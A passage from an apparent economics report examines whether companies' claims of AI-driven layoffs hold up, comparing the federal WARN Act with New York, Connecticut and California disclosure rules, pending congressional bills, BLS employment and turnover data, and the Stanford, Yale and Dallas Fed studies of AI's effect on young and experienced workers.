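The evidence fits selective emphasis better than complete honesty or widespread lying. Companies that wanted to look modern or efficient had reasons to stress AI, and companies worried about their employees had reasons to leave it out. The most convincing claims name the work AI took over and the system that does it, as IBM could for routine HR requests.

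### What employers have to tell the government

Government notices could provide a better record than press releases, but federal law requires employers to disclose little about why people are losing their jobs. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Those people must also make up at least a third of the staff there, unless the site is closing or the layoff covers at least 500 people. A company with 3,000 employees on one campus could therefore lay off 400 of them without a federal notice.

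The federal WARN Act doesn't require employers to say whether AI played a part in layoffs. It also doesn't cover small layoffs spread across many offices, voluntary buyouts, or jobs that companies leave unfilled. Several states have added to the federal rules, and New York was the first to ask employers about automation.

#### New York's checkbox

New York's WARN law covers employers with 50 or more employees and layoffs of as few as 25 people. Employers must file a WARN form at least 90 days before the layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology.

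In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York and none cited AI, according to The National Law Review. It concludes that either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in the state or companies aren't reporting it.

Chance is a third possibility. Employers across the country cited AI for 4.7% of the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025. If the same share of New York's notices had cited it, the state would have received seven or eight:

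160 × 4.7% = 7.5

But 4.7% is a share of jobs, and large employers such as Amazon can account for thousands of AI-attributed cuts with one announcement. The share of companies citing AI was probably much lower. If it was only 1%, the chance of getting no such notice from 160 companies would be about one in five:

0.99^160 = 20%

The lack of ticked boxes is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that employers lied. The wording also lets many companies honestly leave the box empty. Automation hasn't contributed to a layoff in the usual sense if a company cuts salespeople to pay for a data centre. A company that expects AI to do the work next year could also argue that automation hasn't contributed yet.

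Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, thinks the rule is too vague. He said that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The form is still a useful test for AI washing. If a company tells investors that AI made its employees unnecessary but leaves the box empty for the same layoff, the discrepancy needs explaining.

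#### New rules in Connecticut and California

Connecticut has required a similar disclosure since 1 October 2026, under an act that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May, according to FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026). Employers filing a federal WARN notice in the state must say whether the job losses are "related to" their use of AI or another technological change, Ogletree Deakins reports.

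"Related to" is broad enough to include some reorganisations, so Connecticut may get more positive answers than New York. But those answers will be harder to interpret, because a company that introduces ordinary accounting software and dismisses 60 clerks would have to answer yes, just like one that replaces them with an AI agent. Connecticut's rule also uses the federal thresholds, so it misses smaller layoffs that New York would record.

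California's law asks for much more detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, as Senate Bill 951, on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the final text, which applies when AI or other automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer's notice must then give:

- the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost substantially because of automation
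- the tasks that AI or other technology will take over
- the type of AI or other technology responsible
- a statement at the top that the notice is for a "technology displacement"

The state's employment department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide overview every quarter. This should make replacement claims much easier to check, because an employer must connect particular jobs with particular tasks. Journalists could later ask whether the technology does those tasks or whether the company has hired people to do them again.

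California is also a good place to collect this information. Employers there announced 137,050 cuts between January and November, 20% of the national total, although some of those jobs would have been elsewhere because Challenger often assigns cuts to a company's headquarters. The state requires notices for layoffs of 50 or more people at a site that has employed at least 75, without the federal condition that the layoffs affect a third of the staff.

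The law doesn't define "in substantial part", which leaves employers a good deal of room to interpret it. A June version would have been even easier to avoid because it covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or automation, so a company could have escaped it by pointing to any other cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The final law doesn't change the existing penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

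Giella gives July 2027 as the law's starting date. The final text doesn't contain that date, and California laws that don't specify one usually take effect on 1 January. In either case, none of the 2026 layoffs will have produced one of the new notices.

The law also requires the employment department to report on hiring by January 2028. The report can recommend a public notice for when an employer permanently stops hiring for a job because of AI, but for now companies do not have to report jobs they leave unfilled. In an analysis of an earlier draft of the law, the California State Assembly noted that policymakers lacked reliable data on hiring freezes as well as layoffs.

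#### New York's proposed annual reports

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require employers to report how many jobs they had decided not to refill because of AI. The AI Labor Information Act would apply to publicly traded companies, and to businesses with more than 50 employees, that operate in the state. Each year, they would also report how many employees AI had displaced, how many hours of work it had removed or added, and how many jobs it had created. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes the bill and its supporters' call in late August for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

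The bill would require a company that shrinks its finance department through attrition to report the change, even if it never dismissed anyone. The bill would also record jobs that AI created, which layoff notices leave out.

The penalties are small for a large company. A business that misses the 1 March deadline could be fined up to $500 a day, according to Thompson Coburn. A full year's delay would cost at most:

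$500 × 365 = $182,500

That is less than one year's pay and benefits for many software engineers. A company that files within 90 days of a warning might pay nothing. The state would publish only combined figures by industry, region and business size, so outsiders could not use the reports to compare a company's answer with what it told investors.

#### One layoff under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose a company dismisses 300 of the 600 people at one site. A chatbot has taken over the work of 100 support agents, the company is cutting 150 salespeople to help pay for a data centre, and it no longer needs 50 recruiters because it is hiring less. It also leaves 40 accounting posts unfilled because of AI. If each rule applied to the site and the company answered truthfully, it would disclose the following.

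| Rule | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | 300 job losses, with nothing about AI |
| New York's current form | Automation contributed, and the technology was a chatbot |
| Connecticut | The layoffs are related to AI or another technological change |
| California SB 951 | 100 support jobs, the tasks the chatbot will do and the type of AI |
| New York's proposed annual report | 100 people displaced and 40 posts not refilled |

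If a company cut 300 jobs and AI accounted for only a third of them, it might argue in California that AI didn't cause a "substantial part" of the layoff. It could then file an ordinary notice there. The company would tell New York and Connecticut that technology played a part, but readers could easily assume that technology explained all 300 job losses.

The 150 salespeople would probably not count as AI-related layoffs under any of these rules, although the company dismissed them to pay for AI. The rules will be much better at identifying jobs replaced by AI than jobs cut to fund it, so layoffs like Meta's, which the company said would help offset its investments, could be largely absent from the new data. A low number of positive answers would not mean that AI spending had no effect on jobs.

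### The bills in Congress

A national rule would allow comparisons between states. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. The bill would require businesses and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Two Democratic representatives and the Republican delegate from Guam introduced a House version in June 2026. The proposal had not become law by early December, according to Giella.

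Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's House sponsors, said it would provide data on hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement as well as layoffs. But companies would still decide which job losses are related to AI, and companies with the same facts might give different answers.

Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, relies less on those decisions. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, supports it. It would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but would also add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between jobs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged lawmakers to set common definitions so that researchers could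 "compare apples to apples".

Liya Palagashvili, who studies labour policy at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested testing companies' claims by linking their survey answers about AI to their later hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare businesses that use AI with similar ones that don't, without relying on the reasons companies give for layoffs. She also wanted employers to include each worker's occupation in the wage records they already file, which would show which jobs were growing or shrinking even when a company announced nothing.

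## What US employment data show

Companies choose which job cuts to announce and how to explain them, but official surveys also count the layoffs and hires that nobody announces. US employers laid off or dismissed 1.67 million people in July 2026 alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The month had 22 working days:

1,666,000 ÷ 22 = about 76,000 people a day

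The 139,156 technology cuts announced in the first half of the year equal less than two ordinary working days of layoffs across the country. Layoffs overall were low in 2026. According to Carter (2026) in *Job Market*, the October total was 1.567 million. That was 1% of all jobs, a rate that Irwin (2026) describes in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* as close to a historic low.

Unemployment was 4.1% in October, when 7.1 million people were out of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It then fell to 4.0%, as Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported. Suppose that every one of the 139,156 announced cuts had put an American out of work, all at the same time. They would have raised the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point:

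139,156 ÷ 170.7 million people in the labour force = 0.08%

A low national rate can hide heavy losses in one industry, so the figures for software and computer services are better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than the national total.

### How the official surveys work

In its monthly *payroll survey*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks roughly 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th. These employers account for about 26% of all payroll jobs. The survey measures the net change in employment, so it shows whether new hires made up for layoffs. The Bureau revises each figure twice as late answers arrive, and once a year it checks the results against tax records.

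In November, the survey showed a loss of 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The margin of error on the monthly national change is about 122,000 jobs, so the true change was probably between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the expected gain. The same release lowered the September and October figures by a combined 78,000.

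The *survey of job openings and turnover* is much smaller, covering about 21,000 workplaces. It separates hires from departures, and divides departures into quits, layoffs and a third group that includes retirements. Its layoff count includes people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs have ended, which is one reason the total is so large. Microsoft's spring retirements probably count as retirements, not layoffs.

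The unemployment rate comes from a third survey, of about 60,000 households.

Layoffs can take months to appear in the payroll figures, because those figures include anyone an employer still pays as staff. Amazon gave employees 90 days to look for another job within the company, so many of the Americans it cut in January may have stayed in the data until late April or May.

### Why no official category equals "tech"

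The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies each workplace by its main activity, regardless of which company owns it. Workers at an Amazon warehouse count under transportation and warehousing, as Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) points out. A programmer in an insurer's claims office counts under finance, while a receptionist at a software company counts under software publishing.

News reports often use the "information" sector as a stand-in for technology. The sector includes software publishers, data centres and search engines, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. It leaves out computer systems design, which covers custom programming and IT services and employs almost as many people as the whole information sector. It also leaves out chipmakers, which are classified as manufacturing.

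CompTIA, which provides IT training and certifications, builds its own technology category from the Bureau's data. It put employment at technology companies at about 5.3 million in late 2025, according to Georgia CEO's *Latest Employment Data Reflects Drag on Tech Hiring* (2026). The information sector had 2.9 million jobs around then, so the choice of definition can nearly double the industry's measured size.

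The categories can also make a change of employer look like a lost job. Wolf Street suggests that many information workers have moved to workplaces in other categories and do much the same work there, but it gives no figure.

### Employment in software and computer services

The table uses the payroll survey's seasonally adjusted figures, in thousands of jobs. The first six rows are the parts of the information sector.

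| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 903.5 | 880.0 | −23.5 | −2.6% |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480.7 | 454.8 | −25.9 | −5.4% |
| Search portals, libraries and other information services | 183.7 | 184.3 | +0.6 | +0.3% |
| Telecommunications | 594.1 | 559.1 | −35.0 | −5.9% |
| Film and sound recording | 348.0 | 328.4 | −19.6 | −5.6% |
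| Broadcasting and content providers | 342.8 | 327.6 | −15.2 | −4.4% |
| **Information, total** | **2,853** | **2,734** | **−119** | **−4.2%** |
| Computer systems design | 2,379.7 | 2,354.1 | −25.6 | −1.1% |
| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 990.7 | 1,008.3 | +17.6 | +1.8% |
| **All US payroll jobs** | **158,408** | **159,293** | **+885** | **+0.6%** |

The information sector lost 119,000 jobs in a year when total employment grew. Telecommunications, film and broadcasting account for almost 60% of that loss, so it is weaker evidence of trouble in technology than it looks. AI may have affected some jobs in those industries too, but the losses there have little to do with the layoffs at Oracle or Meta.

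The four categories closest to what most people mean by software and internet companies are publishing, computing infrastructure, search portals and computer systems design. Together they lost about 74,000 jobs, or 1.9%, over 12 months. Challenger counted roughly 185,000 announced technology cuts in the same period. Many of those cuts fell abroad or had not happened yet, and companies were also hiring.

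Software publishers had kept almost all of their pandemic job growth as of 2025. *Employment for Information* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, sets their 2017 employment at 100. The index rose from 146.6 in 2021 to 168.0 in 2022, then stayed between 168 and 172 through 2025, despite three years of widely reported layoffs. This supports Moretti's view that companies still had pandemic-era hiring to reverse when the 2026 cuts began.

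The decline in 2026 is clearer in the monthly figures for publishing as a whole, which combine software with newspapers and books. FRED's *All Employees, Publishing Industries* (2026) shows employment falling from 893,400 in June to 880,000 in October, or about 3,400 jobs a month. More than half of the year's loss came in those four months, after announced technology cuts had peaked. This may be because workers stay on the payroll for a while after cuts are announced, or because companies were shrinking without announcing cuts, by not replacing people who left.

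The information sector as a whole seems to have stopped shrinking. It lost 21,000 jobs in August, 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October, then gained 1,000 in November, according to Wolf Street. The last two changes are well within the survey's margin of error, but the trend matches the slowdown in announced cuts.

### Hiring and layoffs in the information sector

The turnover survey doesn't publish separate figures for software. The table gives its figures for the information sector up to July 2026, in thousands.

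| Information sector | July 2025 | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | 157 | 82 | 72 | 89 | 96 |
| Hires | 70 | 78 | 79 | 73 | 68 |
| Layoffs and dismissals | 39 | 55 | 44 | 54 | 40 |
| Quits | 36 | 26 | 32 | 28 | 26 |

Between April and July, the months with the most technology layoffs, employers in the sector laid off about 193,000 people and hired 298,000. The sector still shrank because about 130,000 others quit, retired or left for other reasons, and employers did not replace everyone.

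The share of information workers who were laid off rose from 1.3% in March 2025 to 2.4% in March 2026, the largest increase of any sector, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. It describes the 2026 rate as nearly five times the US average, but the average was 1.2%, so the rate was only twice as high. The "nearly five times" figure seems to fit the size of the increase rather than the rate.

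Indeed Hiring Lab warned that March might foreshadow worse figures in April and May. Instead, the layoff rate fell to 2.0% in April and 1.6% in May. It returned to 2.0% in June and was 1.4% in July, the same as a year earlier. If AI were replacing workers on a lasting basis, layoffs should have stayed high. July's figure alone is not enough to rule that out, particularly in a small sector where the survey's errors are large.

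The fall in quits may have led to more layoffs. About 1.3% of information workers quit in July 2025, but only 1.0% in July 2026. Suppose that a company with 10,000 employees wants to shrink by 2,000 in a year and hires nobody:

At 1.3% a month: about 1,560 quit, so it lays off 440

At 1.0% a month: about 1,200 quit, so it lays off 800

The company nearly doubles its layoffs without changing its AI plans or its target headcount. Employees who see few openings elsewhere stay in their jobs, so employers have to lay off more people to reach the same headcount.

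### Job postings and first jobs

Job postings give an earlier signal than payrolls. In spring 2026, Indeed had about 30% fewer postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support than before the pandemic. At the end of April, postings for all jobs were 2.4% above their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). About 5.4% of postings mentioned AI, so demand for AI skills was still far too small to make up for the shortfall in IT postings.

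Openings in the information sector were also down 39% in July from a year earlier, yet hires fell by only 3%. Employers may have advertised fewer jobs that they didn't urgently need to fill. If so, the fall in postings exaggerates how much harder it has become to get hired.

By autumn, openings were rising in some of the office jobs that seem most exposed to AI. Irwin reports that finance and insurance added 162,000 openings in October, and professional and business services, which include computer systems design, added 108,000. Openings across the economy rose by only 214,000, so they must have fallen in other industries. Employers in these two sectors don't appear to think AI has removed their need for staff, though an opening is only an intention to hire.

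People looking for a first job are hard to identify in any of these figures. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the industry of their last job, so a computer-science graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed technology worker. She is instead counted among October's 778,000 unemployed "new entrants", a group that covers all fields. If companies use AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners, much of the effect won't appear in layoff counts or industry unemployment rates. The effect of IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring would be just as hard to see in those figures.

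### Separating AI from interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Several changes affected technology companies in 2022. Interest rates rose, the pandemic boom ended, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. US companies also had to start spreading the tax deduction for software development over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad, instead of taking it all at once.

The tax change could be expensive for a small software company. Suppose that it earns $1 million and spends all of it on American programmers, so it makes no profit. Under the old rule it owed no tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year:

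($1,000,000 − $100,000) × 21% = $189,000 in tax

In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. If the tax rule had been the main obstacle to hiring, software jobs should have started to recover then. Publishing and computer systems design both lost jobs over the following year, so the tax rule is a poor explanation for the 2026 decline. It remains a plausible explanation for the hiring slowdown of 2023 and 2024.

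#### Young workers in the Stanford payroll study

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University tried to control for these other causes in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

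The 13% comes from comparing groups within the same company in the same month. Suppose that a company starts with 100 young employees in exposed jobs, such as programming, and 100 in less exposed ones. Higher interest rates force it to save money, and it ends up with 80 and 92:

80 ÷ 92 = 0.87, a relative decline of 13%

Higher interest rates, weak sales or general over-hiring would affect both groups, so comparing them removes most of the effect. The method fails if a cause affects exposed jobs more, as the tax rule did by raising the cost of programmers but not of receptionists. To check this, the researchers left out computer occupations and then technology companies, and still found a decline. Over-hiring in technology and the tax rule are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

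ADP's customers don't perfectly represent American employers, and the study's exposure rankings are estimates of what AI could do, not records of how each company uses it. The data also end before the 2026 layoffs. The study is still good evidence that AI reduced opportunities for young workers in some occupations. It doesn't support the idea that AI was already replacing experienced staff, who made up much of the 2026 cuts at companies like Amazon and Oracle.

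#### The Yale Budget Lab's mix of occupations

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), a Yale Budget Lab report by Martha Gimbel and colleagues, found much less change. It used the household survey to build an index of how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. If a workforce split evenly between offices and shops became 45% office and 55% shop workers, the index would be 5%, because five in every 100 workers would have to switch back to restore the old mix.

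In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the index rose only slightly faster than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread in the 1990s. Some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT existed. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI stayed about the same. The Yale researchers didn't try to separate AI's effects from those of interest rates or taxes. They reasoned that if all causes together had changed the labour market so little, AI alone could not have disrupted it much.

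Both results can be correct. If companies employ fewer 23-year-old programmers and more 40-year-old ones, the Stanford measure falls while the share of programmers stays the same. Suppose 10 of every 100 programmers are aged 22 to 25. A 13% decline in that group removes about one programmer in 100, which is hard to notice in a survey of the whole workforce. The researchers disagree more about what will happen next, since the Stanford paper's title presents young workers as an early warning.

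#### Two Federal Reserve analyses from 2026

Two analyses from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas help explain the difference. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (2026) used the household survey and found a similar decline among the young, mainly because fewer of them moved into those jobs, not because of layoffs. AI's effect on beginners therefore looks more like IBM's 2023 hiring pause than Block's mass dismissal.

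In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026), J. Scott Davis, an economist at the bank, found that wages in computer systems design had risen faster than the national average since late 2022, even though employment there had fallen. He argues that AI can replace the textbook knowledge of new graduates but makes experience more valuable.

Part of that rise in wages could come from firms employing fewer junior workers. A firm with ten senior programmers on $100,000 and ten juniors on $60,000 pays an average of $80,000. If five juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to about $86,700, although nobody has received a raise. Davis's explanation is more convincing where experienced workers' own pay went up.

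### What happens to dismissed technology workers

In October 2026, 6.4% of information workers were unemployed, compared with 3.9% of all workers before seasonal adjustment. The 6.4% represents about 171,000 people whose last job was in the information sector, which includes film crews and telephone engineers. It is unclear whether the rate has risen over the year, because the government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting household data in October 2025.

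None of the monthly figures shows how long dismissed software workers take to find another job. A rough comparison is possible by dividing the number of unemployed people by the average number laid off each month between April and July:

Information: 171,000 ÷ 48,250 = 3.5 months

All private employers: 5.03 million ÷ 1.64 million = 3.1 months

These would be the average times out of work if everyone who lost a job became unemployed and nobody became unemployed in any other way. Some people go straight to a new job, and some of the unemployed quit their jobs, so the actual times could be quite different. Still, the comparison suggests that information workers spend somewhat longer looking for work than other people do. In October, 27.6% of unemployed people across all industries had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

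Finding a job may have become slightly easier during the year. The economist Guy Berger calculates in *JOLTS Preview (October)* (2026) that hiring across the economy was 1.7% higher than in the second half of 2025, while layoffs were 2.3% lower. He writes that it is "still very hard to find a job, but getting gradually easier". Technology workers may be doing worse than workers overall.

Even less is known about what dismissed workers earn in their next jobs. Every two years, the Bureau asks people who lost a job in the previous three years whether they have found another and what it pays. On that schedule, people dismissed in 2026 will first appear in the January 2028 survey. Average wages in computer systems design are rising, but they don't show what dismissed workers now earn, because they cover only people employed in that industry. The average excludes, for example, a programmer who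 took a pay cut to work for a hospital.

### Why large cuts at a few companies barely change national totals

Suppose a country has a million jobs, 24,000 of them in software, which is roughly the American proportion. Five software companies with a total of 5,000 employees find that AI can do a fifth of their work, and each lays off a fifth of its staff. Of the 1,000 people laid off, 300 find jobs at other software companies, 300 find jobs in banks, hospitals and other businesses, and 400 are still looking.

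| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five companies | 5,000 | 4,000 | −20% |
| All software companies | 24,000 | 23,300 | −2.9% |
| The whole country | 1,000,000 | 999,600 | −0.04% |

In this example, 1,000 people lost their jobs to AI, but national employment fell by only 0.04%. At the rates in the turnover survey, employers in a country of that size would also lay off about 10,000 people and hire 32,000 in an ordinary month, which would easily hide the loss.

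The same percentage of American jobs would be about 64,000, or half the payroll survey's monthly margin of error. The 142,393 cuts that employers in all industries attributed to AI between January and November only slightly exceed that margin. Steady national employment is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, but it can't show whether Block or IBM replaced the people they said they did.

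Spending on AI also creates jobs in other industries. Specialised contractors working on non-residential buildings, such as electricians, employed 101,000 more people in October 2026 than a year earlier, more than the 74,000 jobs lost in the four software and internet categories. Many of those contractors were building factories or offices, but Wolf Street attributes much of the strength in construction to AI infrastructure. Total national employment can therefore stay the same when a company cuts programmers' jobs to help pay for a data centre, because building it creates work for electricians.
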